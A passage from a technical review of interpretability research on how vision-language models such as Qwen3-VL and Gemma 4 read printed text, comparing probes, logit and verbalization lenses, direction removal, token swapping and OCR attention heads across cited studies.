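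Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, are more skeptical that CLIP-style models represent meaning. They used pairs of synonyms, which look different but mean the same, and pairs of words that look alike but differ in meaning. Accuracy on meaning improved in the later layers, but they attribute most of the gain to the layers distinguishing spellings better. A clear distinction in meaning appeared only in the final block.

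Karki and colleagues partly agree. They compared photographs with the correct printed name and with a word that differs by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In CLIP's early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about equally similar to both words. Only in the deepest layers was it more similar to "horse". Their CLIP encoder has 32 blocks, so a depth of 0.9 is block 29, and the two studies' findings differ only for the last few blocks. This difference hardly affects a probe for printed digits, which relies on spelling rather than meaning.

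In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found that the ability to read text in images emerges abruptly after substantial training. Karki and colleagues contrast this with the link between text and meaning, which develops more gradually. The abrupt emergence suggests that reading text is a separate skill from recognizing what is in a picture, but it doesn't imply a sudden change across layers.

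### Turning image tokens into words

All this evidence comes from encoders, most of them outside a vision-language model. Another approach is to take the image tokens at the language model's input and look for the words they correspond to.

A language model has a matrix, W_U, that converts the final hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to a hidden state a from an earlier layer:

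logit lens(a) = softmax(W_U × norm(a))

Here norm is the model's final normalization step. The logit lens requires no training and outputs a probability for each vocabulary entry. However, an early hidden state may represent a word in a different form from the final hidden states that W_U normally decodes. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the nine models trained for the study, the logit lens produced meaningful descriptions for fewer than a quarter of the image tokens in the lower layers. The logit lens can also predict the next word instead of returning the word in the image. For a token that covered the printed word "couch", one of its outputs was "potato".

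In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) use the model's own attention heads to correct for the difference in form. Their verbalization lens has five steps.

1. Print random English words on photographs and have the model transcribe them.
2. Score every attention head. Take the head's output at the last position, just before the model answers, apply the logit lens to it, and record the probability of the printed word. Average this over 1,024 images.
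3. Keep the 10% of heads with the highest scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B that is 115 of 1,152 heads, mostly in late layers. Replacing their outputs with average values eliminates the model's ability to transcribe the words, while doing the same to random late-layer heads has less effect.
4. Add up what these heads do. If a head attends only to a token with hidden state a, it contributes W_O W_V a, where W_V and W_O are its value and output matrices. The sum over the selected heads is a single matrix, L = Σ W_O W_V.
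5. Multiply an image token by L and apply the logit lens to the result:

verbalization lens(a) = softmax(W_U × norm(L × a))

The last step approximates what would happen if all the selected heads attended to that one token. The token can come from any layer, including L0. If it represents "pathway" in a direction that W_U cannot decode, the heads can convert it into one that W_U can decode.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the lens returns "pathway" for a token over the printed word "PATHWAY". It also works on tokens without text, returning "cloud" for a patch of cloud. It produces such words from layer 0 onward, where the plain logit lens returns mostly noise.

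Unlike the six-class probe, the verbalization lens needs no labels. It can output anything in the model's vocabulary and uses weights the model also uses to transcribe text, so a correct output is evidence that the model has connected the printed shape with the word.

However, the evidence for printed words at L0 consists of examples, and the measurements concern objects. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the lens gives a word such as "backpack" a higher probability for photographs that contain the object than for photographs that don't. The lens separated the two groups almost perfectly at all layers. Feucht and colleagues number the 28 layers of Qwen3-VL-2B from 0 to 27, so layer 0 could be either the input to the first block or its output. They describe layer 0 as what the image encoder passes to the language model, which suggests that it is the input.

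A similar test would work on Shalankin's images, because Qwen3-VL's vocabulary has an entry for each digit. The lens would be informative only for 2, 4, 6 and 8, since every image contains a 1 and a 0 in "/10".

Krojer and colleagues provide a second line of evidence with a method called LatentLens. They ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the words' hidden states at several layers. For each image token, they searched for the most similar stored states. On average across 15 models, this gave meaningful descriptions for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

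In nine of those models, training changed only the projector that connects the encoder to the language model. Those two parts stayed frozen, so neither could adapt to the other. Even so, in one of these models, which used a CLIP encoder, the closest matches for tokens over printed text were exactly the printed words. This is hard to explain unless the encoder had already done most of the reading. With a DINO encoder, the closest matches for similar tokens were only generic words such as "screenshot". This fits the finding that DINO represents letters without linking them to meaning, but both results are examples rather than measurements.

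Image tokens at the language model's input were usually most similar to the hidden states of words in its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than its first layers. If this also holds for printed digits, the language model receives a printed digit in a form that a digit given as text reaches only after several layers.

### Models without a vision encoder

A few recent models have no vision encoder, so the language model must recognize text itself. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models all have a vision encoder except the 12B version. That model cuts the image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies the 6,912 color values of each square by one matrix to produce an image token, so no digit is recognized before L0.

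Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the early layers of these models take over the encoder's role. They placed different captions before the same photograph, so that the image tokens could attend to the text, and measured how much the tokens changed. In Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers, the image tokens hardly changed until layer 12, after which the caption's effect grew rapidly. In Inkling-Small, a 42-layer model from Thinking Machines, the image tokens stayed almost the same until layer 10 and changed only slightly afterward.

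The models also don't seem to need to combine different kinds of input early. On 1,142 questions that require both an image and a sound recording, Harwath and colleagues found that processing the image, sound and text separately through the early layers and then joining them gave the same accuracy as processing them together from the start.

Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, examined how much of the original image survives in image tokens. They trained decoders to reconstruct the image and then to read five-character codes from the reconstruction. Using the tokens at the input, they recovered 42 of 48 codes with Gemma 4 and 46 with Fuyu, neither of which has an encoder. They recovered none with Qwen3-VL, InternVL or LLaVA-1.5, which have encoders, although the reconstructions nearly always showed where the code was.

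The attack works only if the strokes of each character survive, so its failure does not necessarily mean that the encoder discarded the text. If a token represented the letter K but not its exact appearance, the decoder would fail, but the language model could still transcribe the K. The models also received the pages at different resolutions. Judging by the token grids, the image was about 1,056 pixels wide for Gemma 4 and 320 for Qwen3-VL. Resolution is probably not the whole explanation, since Fuyu's image was only about 480 pixels wide and InternVL's about 448.

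In Gemma 4, pixel detail fades with depth. The correlation between edges in the reconstructed and original images falls from 0.31 at layer 0 to 0.23 at layer 6 and 0.10 at layer 12. Captions begin to affect the image tokens at around the same depth. Plausibly, the first dozen layers convert pixels into something more abstract, much as a separate encoder would.

Probing Gemma 4 12B for Shalankin's numbers would make a good comparison with Gemma 4 E4B, which, unlike the 12B model, has an encoder. In E4B, probe accuracy reaches 99% at layer 6. If the 12B model needed many more layers to reach the same accuracy, the difference would give an estimate of how much the encoder contributes to reading the numbers, though only a rough one because the models also differ in size and training.

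### What could the rise at L4 to L12 be?

These results make it unlikely that models with an encoder start reading at L4 or later. In CLIP, text becomes usable about halfway through the encoder, and printed words can be decoded from image tokens with two different lenses at or very near the language model's input. The rise in probe accuracy more likely reflects how the model processes the number after reading it.

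If Shalankin's probes used the last token, the simplest explanation is that attention had not yet moved the number to that token. This would also help explain why MiniCPM-V-4 passes 95% well before Gemma 3 4B even though their encoders are similar, since their language models could collect information from the image at different depths.

If the probes used an average over the image tokens, averaging could have made the number's signal too weak to detect until the language model strengthened it or copied it to more tokens.

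The language model may still do part of the recognition. Shalankin's digits are small and can fall across several image tokens, while Feucht and colleagues used large type. The encoder might recognize a large word but pass on a small digit as separate fragments, which the language model would then have to combine through attention among the image tokens. Results from one kind of image may also not carry over to another. In Feucht and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 93% of words printed on photographs but only 5% of the same kind of words on a plain white background.

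Training the vision encoder together with the language model gives no obvious advantage in this small comparison. Qwen trained Qwen3-VL this way, which could have led the encoder to supply text in a convenient form. Google DeepMind kept the Gemma 4 encoder frozen while it pretrained the language model. Gemma 4 E4B passes 95% at L6 and Qwen3-VL-4B at L7.

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by recording where each number was printed and probing the image tokens that cover it. If accuracy on those tokens were high at L0 while accuracy at the last token was at chance, the later rise would come from the model moving the number to the last token. If accuracy were high on those tokens but low for the average, that would suggest that averaging dilutes the signal. If accuracy on those tokens also started low and rose between L4 and L12, the language model would be doing some of the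 reading, or at least making the numbers easier to separate. Saving the hidden states after both attention and the feed-forward network in each block would then show which one is responsible, as it did for CLIP's cls token.

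## At which layers does the model use the text?

A probe can show that a layer's hidden states contain the printed number, but not that the model's answer depends on them. For example, the image tokens' hidden states after the last block have no effect on the answer, which comes from the last token alone, but a probe on them might still identify the number every time.

To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change something inside it and measure how the output changes, which is called a causal intervention. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared interventions with probes in a 12-layer vision network they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They used activation patching, in which they ran the network on two images with different counts and copied the hidden state at one position from one run into the other. If the altered run's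 answer moved toward the other image's count, the network was using that hidden state.

| Position | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch with a shape | Middle | Low | Can change the answer |
| Image patch with a shape | Final | Above 90% | None |
| Summary (cls) token | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| Summary (cls) token | Final | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

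The probes therefore failed on hidden states that the network used and succeeded on ones that it did not use. The low accuracy in the middle layers may partly reflect a lack of data. The probes had only 750 training images for vectors with 768 entries, so few that a linear probe could fit any labels. A lack of data does not as easily explain the successes on unused hidden states.

### Removing the directions that text adds

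Steinberg and Gal tested where text matters by deleting part of the hidden states. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Take photographs from EgoTextVQA, a set of first-person images with signs, labels and screens. Make a copy of each one in which an inpainting model covers the text with plausible background.
2. Run both versions through the model and subtract their hidden states at each layer:

Δh = h(original) − h(inpainted)

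3. Find the principal components of the differences from 315 images.
4. On other images, remove the directions of the first N components from the hidden state of every token while the model answers a question about the text.

If pc₁, pc₂, … are the directions, each of length 1, the last step replaces h with

h′ = h − Σ (h·pcᵢ) pcᵢ

where the sum runs from 1 to N. For example, take a hidden state with two entries, h = (5, 5), and one direction, pc = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·pc is 7, so h′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has no component along pc, and the component at right angles to pc is unchanged.

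In Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component at L17 explained 72.9% of the variance in the differences. As a control, Steinberg and Gal inpainted random boxes that contained no text. In this control, the first component explained only 12.3% of the variance, and removing the resulting directions lowered accuracy on text questions by 0.1 percentage points. The effect of the original directions is therefore specific to text and not caused by inpainting.

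The meaning of these directions is less clear. They come from comparing images with and without text, so the strongest ones may encode the presence or amount of text, not its characters. A single direction is unlikely to encode arbitrary words. Shalankin's probe tests for the content of text rather than its presence, because every image contains text and only the number varies.

The table shows the largest drop in accuracy for each model and dataset, in percentage points, with the layer where it occurred and its relative depth. The directions always came from EgoTextVQA. OCRBench covers many kinds of text, and InfoVQA contains questions about infographics.

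| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 at L18 (0.50) | 30.8 at L30 (0.83) | 22.0 at L4 (0.11) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 at L26 (0.93) | 20.0 at L26 (0.93) | 72.0 at L26 (0.93) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 44.3 at L8 (0.25) | 4.0 at L1 (0.03) | 18.0 at L10 (0.31) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 at L2 (0.06) | 69.0 at L2 (0.06) | 29.0 at L17 (0.47) |

Directions learned from street signs and screens also suppress the reading of infographics, which suggests that the models process different kinds of text in partly the same way. The location of the peak is less stable. Phi-4's 4-point drop on OCRBench is probably too small to locate the peak, since it is the largest of many noisy measurements. All four InfoVQA drops are whole numbers, as they would be with 100 test images. With a test set that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 points.

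In Qwen3-VL-4B, sensitivity to text in photographs changes quickly between neighboring layers. Removing five directions at a single layer lowered performance by 13.4 points at L16, 53.6 at L17, 72.7 at L18, 27.3 at L19 and 29.9 at L20. The L18 drop is slightly larger than the summary figure in the table.

Some of the results are erratic, though. Removing one direction from each of L16 to L20 caused a drop of 86.1 points, while removing three from each caused a drop of only 76.3. On RealWorldQA, a set of general questions about photographs, removing five directions at L18 alone lowered accuracy by 13 points, but removing five at each of L17, L18 and L19 raised it by 1. If the drops reflected only lost information, removing more directions should never help. Part of the effect must come from pushing hidden states into unusual positions that later layers handle badly.

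Removing text can also improve other abilities. Removing five directions at L17 to L19 raised accuracy at counting objects from 91.4% to 95.7%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the hidden states.

### Does DeepStack delay the use of text?

Steinberg and Gal argue that the way the image enters a model determines where text matters. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, and its sensitive layers are near the middle, at L16 to L20 in the 4B model and L17 in the 8B model. The sensitive layers come earlier in Phi-4 (L3 to L9) and InternVL3.5 (L2 to L3), which receive the image only at the input. In their account, Qwen3-VL processes text later because its early layers are combining image features.

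The smallest Qwen3-VL model fits this poorly. It also uses DeepStack, but its largest drop is at L26 of 28 on all three datasets, with a second sensitive region at L8 to L15. Steinberg and Gal attribute this to the model's limited capacity. The proposed mechanism is itself doubtful, because Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL relies mostly on the main input for text. In addition, DeepStack's additions end after the third block, more than a dozen layers before L16.

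The early peak in InternVL3.5-4B may not be specific to text either. The side effects of each removal show the problem:

| Directions removed | Drop on text questions | Counting | Spatial questions | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| One at L2 | 68.0 points | 69.2% | 25.0% | 42.0% |
| Five at each of L19 to L22 | 73.2 points | 78.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |

Removing one direction at L2 damages InternVL's vision in general, and Steinberg and Gal conclude that the model's early layers mix text tightly with other visual features. They treat L17 to L24 as control layers and note that removals there barely affect the other tasks. But removing twenty directions across L19 to L22 suppresses text about as strongly as removing the one at L2, with almost no side effects. The best candidate in InternVL, judged by how selectively removal affects text, is around the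 middle of the model, as in Qwen3-VL-4B. Comparing twenty directions with one isn't quite fair, and removing five at L20 alone caused a drop of only 20.6 points, but the result still casts doubt on the contrast between the two designs.

### Swapping and withholding image tokens

*Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025) uses an intervention that is easier to interpret because it leaves the model's text tokens alone. When a model writes its answer, each new token attends to earlier positions through their keys and values, which are vectors that each layer computes from its input. The keys determine how much attention a position receives, and the values are what that attention passes on. The model stores both in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

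Shi and colleagues prepared pairs of images with different words on a blank background. While the model described one image, they replaced the image tokens' keys and values at a single layer with those from the other image, and kept the original ones at every other layer. The swap therefore changes only the image information available to later tokens at that layer.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, swapping at layer 22 changed the text in the model's answer for 92.8% of pairs. Swapping at most other layers had little effect. The effect peaked at layer 12 for counting (87.4%) and at layer 18 for locating an object (100%). Recognizing an object depended mostly on the first ten layers, although later layers had some influence.

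The text measure counts any change in the answer, so a garbled word counts as much as the word from the other image. Shi and colleagues show an example in which the model gives the word from the other image, but they don't report how often this happened.

They also withheld all image tokens from the last layers of the model and tested it on standard benchmarks, including ChartQA, which asks questions about charts. The scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

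| Layers without image tokens | OCRBench | TextVQA | ChartQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| Last 4 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| Last 8 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 86.2 |
| Last 12 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 79.5 |

The model reads fairly well when it has image tokens in its first 24 layers, but hardly at all when it has them only in the first 20. Layers 21 to 24 are therefore critical for reading, which agrees with the peak at layer 22 in the swapping test. The POPE scores show that the model can still recognize objects when it can't read, so the failure is not a general breakdown.

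*When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the same model. Removing every image token worked best at layer 20 for POPE and two other benchmarks, but at around layer 27 for OCRBench and TextVQA.

Other models also use text late. In each row below, the score falls below half its normal value somewhere between the two depths.

| Model | OCRBench score with all layers | Score with image tokens down to the deeper layer | Score with image tokens down to the shallower layer |
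|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.2 | 76.3 (depth 0.86) | 5.5 (depth 0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.8 | 56.4 (depth 0.89) | 17.9 (depth 0.78) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.5 | 31.2 (depth 0.80) | 6.7 (depth 0.60) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.7 (depth 0.75) | 10.1 (depth 0.50) |

All four models receive the image only at the input, yet they all need the image tokens well past the midpoint of their layers. This is evidence against Steinberg and Gal's suggestion that such a design forces a model to finish using the text early, because withholding image tokens from the second half should then do little harm.

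One reason may be that transcription takes many steps. Each time the model writes part of a word, it has to find the next characters in the image. A rating that copies a single printed digit needs only one lookup, so the late layers could matter less for Shalankin's task than for OCRBench.

### Attention heads that copy printed characters

Text can get from the image tokens to the answer only through attention, so some attention heads must carry it. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched for these heads by hiding a passkey in a long text, drawing the text as 2 to 12 images, and asking the model for the passkey. They scored each head by the share of the answer's tokens for which it attended most strongly to an image token covering the answer. They counted a head as an OCR head if it scored above 0.1 on average and in at least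 10% of 1,200 tests.

Baek and colleagues compared attention heads that read text in images with retrieval heads, which do the same for ordinary text by attending to a word that the model then copies. They masked 20 heads of each kind in Qwen2-VL-7B and tested the model on DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, and Natural Questions, which provides its evidence as text.

| Masked heads | DocVQA | Natural Questions |
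|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

Masking OCR heads mainly hurt reading from images, and masking retrieval heads mainly hurt reading from text. Baek and colleagues conclude that the two groups are distinct. They measured a Jaccard similarity between the groups (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) of 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B.

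Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and ranked the heads by how often each attended to the characters the model was writing. They also ranked the heads by how often each copied from ordinary text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 to 17 heads in Qwen2-VL-2B, depending on the material, and 13 to 15 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Two random lists would share about one, since the models have 336 and 448 heads respectively.

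The findings differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Baek and colleagues found about 91% more OCR heads than retrieval heads on average. If that ratio holds in Qwen2-VL-7B, a similarity of 0.347 means that about three-quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads. The same calculation gives only a third for InternVL2-8B, which is still far more than chance. A reasonable interpretation is that models reuse many of their text-copying heads to read images, but also have heads that work mainly on text or mainly on images.

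Interventions support the idea that transcription and text-only search share attention heads, though less clearly in the newer model. Huangfu and colleagues measured transcription error as the number of character edits needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the output or the correct text, whichever was longer. Removing the top 20 text-copying heads from Qwen2-VL-2B raised this error from 0.11 to 0.62. Removing its top 20 heads for transcribing passages lowered recall on a text-only search task from 0.91 to 0.36. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing the top 27 heads for transcribing passages lowered text-only recall only from 1.00 to 0.97, but removing the heads for tables lowered it to 0.41, and removing those for formulas lowered it to 0.34.

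The shared heads are not equally important for all visual tasks. When Huangfu and colleagues removed them from Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy on POPE fell by at most 0.56 points, not significantly more than when they removed random heads from the same layers. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) also identifies heads that locate evidence in long documents of text and images, and reports that removing them severely impairs retrieval. Feucht and colleagues similarly describe text reading as a convenient way to find heads with more general roles.

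### What do the copying heads transmit?

Removing a head shows that it matters, but not what information it carries. Huangfu and colleagues tested what heads carry by swapping values, using pairs of images they made that differ in a single character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". This text is very close to the text in one of Shalankin's rating experiments.

A head's output when the model writes a token is

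output = Σ αⱼ Vⱼ W_O

where αⱼ is the attention to position j, Vⱼ is the value at that position, and W_O is the head's output matrix. Huangfu and colleagues ran the model on the image with the 3 and kept the attention weights fixed. For the shared heads, they replaced only the values at the image tokens covering the digit, taking the new ones from the image with the 8. The heads attended to the same places as before but received the other digit's content.

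The model's preference for one digit over another is the difference between their scores before the softmax. In this example, the swap raised the score for 8 minus the score for 3 from −11.875 to −6.750. The model still wrote 3, but the ratio of 3's probability to 8's fell from about 144,000 to about 850.

Averaged over all pairs in Qwen2-VL-2B, the shifts toward the swapped character were:

| Material | Pairs | Shared heads, correct position | Random heads, correct position | Shared heads, other positions |
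|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 184 | 4.476 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| Tables | 105 | 2.425 | 0.812 | −0.003 |
| Formulas | 128 | 2.498 | 0.168 | −0.003 |

Every pair shifted in the expected direction, so these heads carry the identity of the printed character. But the swap never changed the model's answer, and in the example it closed 43% of the gap between the two digits. The rest of the evidence for the 3 must come through other heads, or from text tokens that had already received the digit at earlier layers.

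The attention heads involved in reading text are spread over much of the model. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average layer of the heads for transcribing passages, weighted by score, is 18.7 of 28. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Steinberg and Gal found 93 heads that attend more to text than to background, clustered in layers 17 to 24 of 36. Removing these heads lowered text accuracy by only 8.2 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 2.1. Steinberg and Gal cite Baek and colleagues as finding OCR heads concentrated at 50–60% of the model's depth. But the heads that Baek and colleagues list for individual characters in Qwen2-VL-7B range from layer 2 to layer 19 of 28. The pairs of characters that share the most heads look alike, such as "1" and "i".

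### Does separability come before use?

The layers from the different methods can be compared by relative depth, although most of them come from different models.

| Method | Model | Layers | Depth | What the layers mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | L7 (98.5%), L14 (100%) | 0.19, 0.39 | A linear classifier can identify the number |
| Removing directions | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | L18, L30 or L4 | 0.50, 0.83 or 0.11 | Later layers can't compensate for losing the strongest text-related directions |
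| Swapping image tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 0.79 | Later tokens take text from the image tokens |
| Withholding image tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 to 24 | 0.75 to 0.86 | The model still needs text from the image tokens |
| Ranking attention heads | Qwen2-VL-2B | 18.7 on average | 0.67 | Heads attend to the characters that the model is writing |

Shalankin notes that the probe saturates at L14, before Steinberg and Gal's sensitive layers (L16 to L20), and calls this order "as expected" because a model must represent information before its behavior can depend on it. The order is weak evidence, because a sensitive peak placed at random among 36 layers would come after L14 in 61% of cases.

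The two studies also used different variants of Qwen3-VL-4B. Shalankin probed the Thinking variant, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers and may therefore take the number from the image long after the last input token. Steinberg and Gal used the Instruct variant, which answers directly. The test images differed too. Shalankin printed six numbers on street photographs, while Steinberg and Gal used natural text and questions about it. Layer numbering is a smaller problem because it doesn't affect the order. Steinberg and Gal place the DeepStack additions at layers 0, 1 and 2, so their L18 is probably L19 in Shalankin's numbering.

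The order also depends on the dataset, which is a bigger difficulty. On OCRBench the peak moves to L30, still after the probe saturates. On InfoVQA it moves to L4, before the probe passes 95% at L7. Even on EgoTextVQA, Qwen3-VL-4B has a smaller sensitive peak at L2. Shalankin's comparison uses only a result in which the peak comes after saturation.

A model can use text that a linear probe fails to identify, either because the text isn't linearly separable yet or because it hasn't reached the probed position. The peak at L4 therefore doesn't refute the general principle.

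An intervention that works at some layer doesn't show that the model uses the text at that layer. Information about the text has to pass through every layer between where it enters and where the model uses it. Erasing all of it from every token at L4 would leave the model unable to read, even if the model used the text only at L30. If removing a few directions at an early layer causes only a small drop in performance, those directions probably held little of the text there. The peak at L18 may therefore mark where the text signal is most concentrated. Swapping image tokens in the cache comes closer to showing where the model uses the text, because it changes only what later tokens receive at one layer.

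The layers reported in different studies could all be stages of one process. The image tokens might contain the digit from the start, and by L7 the last token might have received enough information for a probe to detect it. Around the middle of the model, the text signal might become concentrated in a few directions. In later layers, copying heads might attend to the image again for each character of the answer. No study has tested all these stages in one model on the same images.

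### Why removing a route can mislead

A model may also have more than one route from the image to its answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-4B with questions about objects and their positions. They copied hidden states between runs on two images with the same question but different answers. If ỹ is the correct answer for the second image, the effect of copying its hidden states into the run on the first image is

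(P(ỹ after copying) − P(ỹ for the first image)) / (P(ỹ for the second image) − P(ỹ for the first image))

Suppose the model gives the answer "8" a probability of 5% for a photograph with a printed 2, and 85% for the same photograph with a printed 8. If copying the image tokens at some layer raises the first probability to 45%, the effect is 0.5.

When the task was to name an object, the answer depended on the image tokens. Copying the question's tokens at every layer changed no answers for simple drawings and about 3% of answers for photographs. So the last token seems to take the object's identity directly from the image. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the image at all layers, accuracy did not fall. The model could instead use a copy of that information in the question's tokens.

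Blocking attention shows whether a model can manage without a route, but not whether it normally uses it. The same is true of removing heads or directions. Huangfu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-2B show how well a model can compensate when it reads. Removing the top 10 heads raised its transcription error from 0.012 to 0.028, while removing the top 20 raised it to 0.409. A researcher who stopped at 10 might have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

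Salazar and colleagues did not test text reading, but Shalankin's photographs would suit their method because each one comes in six versions with different numbers. Copying the image tokens, the question's tokens and the last token separately between versions at each layer would show at which layers information about the printed number moves from one group to the next. The result might depend on the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the object's identity went directly to the last token when the question was open, but partly through the question's tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers. A prompt that asks for a score from 0 to 10 lies between the two.

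## Does probe accuracy predict the model's answers?

An intervention tests whether a model uses the text that a probe finds. A simpler check is to ask the model about the text and compare its answers with the probe's predictions. Kawasaki and colleagues did this in three models, with four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The best probe was more accurate than the model's answers for every model and kind of question. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B; guessing would score 50%.

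| Task | Example question | Model's answers | Best last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors and shapes | Is the background black? | 68.0% | 92.8% |
| Word recognition | Is the text in the image "Spencerlan"? | 54.4% | 79.8% |
| Page layout | Is the red boxed region a title? | 66.5% | 92.9% |
| Charts | Is Pale Green the minimum? | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The word-recognition task pairs an image of a single word with either the correct word or a near miss. The near misses are real misreadings by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The probes had 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

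Kawasaki and colleagues report the probe's result at the best of the 64 layers, which slightly overstates its accuracy. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so picking the highest of 64 equally good layers would add about one point, which is small compared with the 25-point gap on word recognition.

Probes on the last token are usually the most accurate, except in the early layers. Their accuracy starts low and rises in sharp steps, at about the same layers for every task. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the largest steps come around layers 12 and 43, and accuracy often peaks before the final layer. Probes on the average of the question's tokens are often the most accurate in the early layers but get worse near the end.

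### Can the question give away the answer?

Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that the models' answers don't fully express what their hidden states contain. For word recognition, however, the question's tokens may partly reveal the label at L0, before any information from the image reaches them. This would explain why probes on those tokens do well so early. The correct spellings are mostly real words, while many of the misreadings, such as "Spencerlan", are not, and a tokenizer tends to split an unfamiliar string into more and odder pieces.

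A probe trained on 100,000 labeled questions could learn that odd spellings are usually wrong. The model received no examples, and nothing in its prompt suggests this.

Kawasaki and colleagues report no question-only control. The easiest would be to replace every image with a plain gray one and retrain the probes. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the original result would not be evidence of reading. Alternatively, the task could use pairs of real words, such as "horse" and "house", with each word correct half the time. As with shape matching, shuffling the labels wouldn't expose the problem.

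*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) shows that a probe can be accurate when the model's answers are not. A probe for whether one object was above another reached 94% accuracy, but the model's accuracy on the same questions was 59% with the real image and 60% with a gray one. The paper attributes the probe's success to a built-in preference for "above", not to anything in the picture.

### Why the answers score so low

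The 54.4% is not a fair measure of how well Qwen2.5-VL 32B reads, because Kawasaki and colleagues removed the 78% of samples that the 3B model got right. Models from the same family probably make similar mistakes. If the 32B model got 12 of every 100 original samples wrong, and 10 of those were among the 22 that remained, its accuracy would be 88% on the original samples and 55% on the remaining ones. The 32B model scores 0.938 out of 1 on the ordinary documents of DocVQA.

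The answers could also suffer from a bad cutoff between yes and no. Imagine that the model internally scores how well the spelling in the question matches the image. Let the scores for correct and incorrect spellings have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that are d apart. If the model says yes above a cutoff that is t below the midpoint, then

accuracy = ½ × [Φ(d/2 + t) + Φ(d/2 − t)]

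where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1.67 and the cutoff at the midpoint, accuracy is 79.8%, which matches the probe. With t = 2.18, the same scores give only 54.4%, because the model accepts nearly every correct spelling but also 91% of the wrong ones. A probe learns its cutoff from the labels, so it avoids this problem. Kawasaki and colleagues don't report how often the model said yes, so it's hard to know how much of the gap comes from such a bias.

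Their fine-tuning experiment gives some evidence against it. They trained different groups of layers on the task, always including the output matrix that turns the final hidden state into words.

| Layers trained | Model's answers | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 79.8% |
| 0–12 | 58.3% | 82.2% |
| 13–43 | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| 44–63 | 54.4% | 79.9% |
| 0–43 | 74.7% | 84.6% |
| 13–63 | 63.0% | 83.7% |
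| All | 68.1% | 84.4% |

Training the last layers changed nothing, but training the middle layers with the same settings raised accuracy by almost 16 points. A bad cutoff should be easy to fix in the last layers, so these results suggest that the information reaches the last token in a form that the later layers can't easily use.

Kawasaki and colleagues say that tuning intermediate layers consistently beats tuning all of them. The middle group alone does so on only two of the four tasks, though on each task some combination that includes it wins. On DocVQA the choice of layers makes little difference, since the best combination raises the score only from 0.938 to 0.949.

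Fine-tuning also makes the original comparison fairer, because the model, like the probe, has then been trained on labeled examples. The best fine-tuned model in the table scores 74.7%, five points below the probe on the untuned model. Much of the original 25-point gap may therefore come from the probe's training, although the fine-tuned model could also have learned the spelling cue.

### Does a gap survive a fairer test?

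In at least one task, probes scored well above the model itself. In *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026), models had to match a marked shape in one image with its exact copy among four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right copy 41% of the time. A probe that compared the hidden states at the annotated locations scored 100%, but it had an unfair advantage because the model has to find those locations itself. A probe limited to the position from which the model answers scored 64%.

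Zhang then used labeled examples to correct any bias in the model's probabilities for the four answers. A gap of 21 points remained. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the same correction removed the gap for shapes with familiar names.

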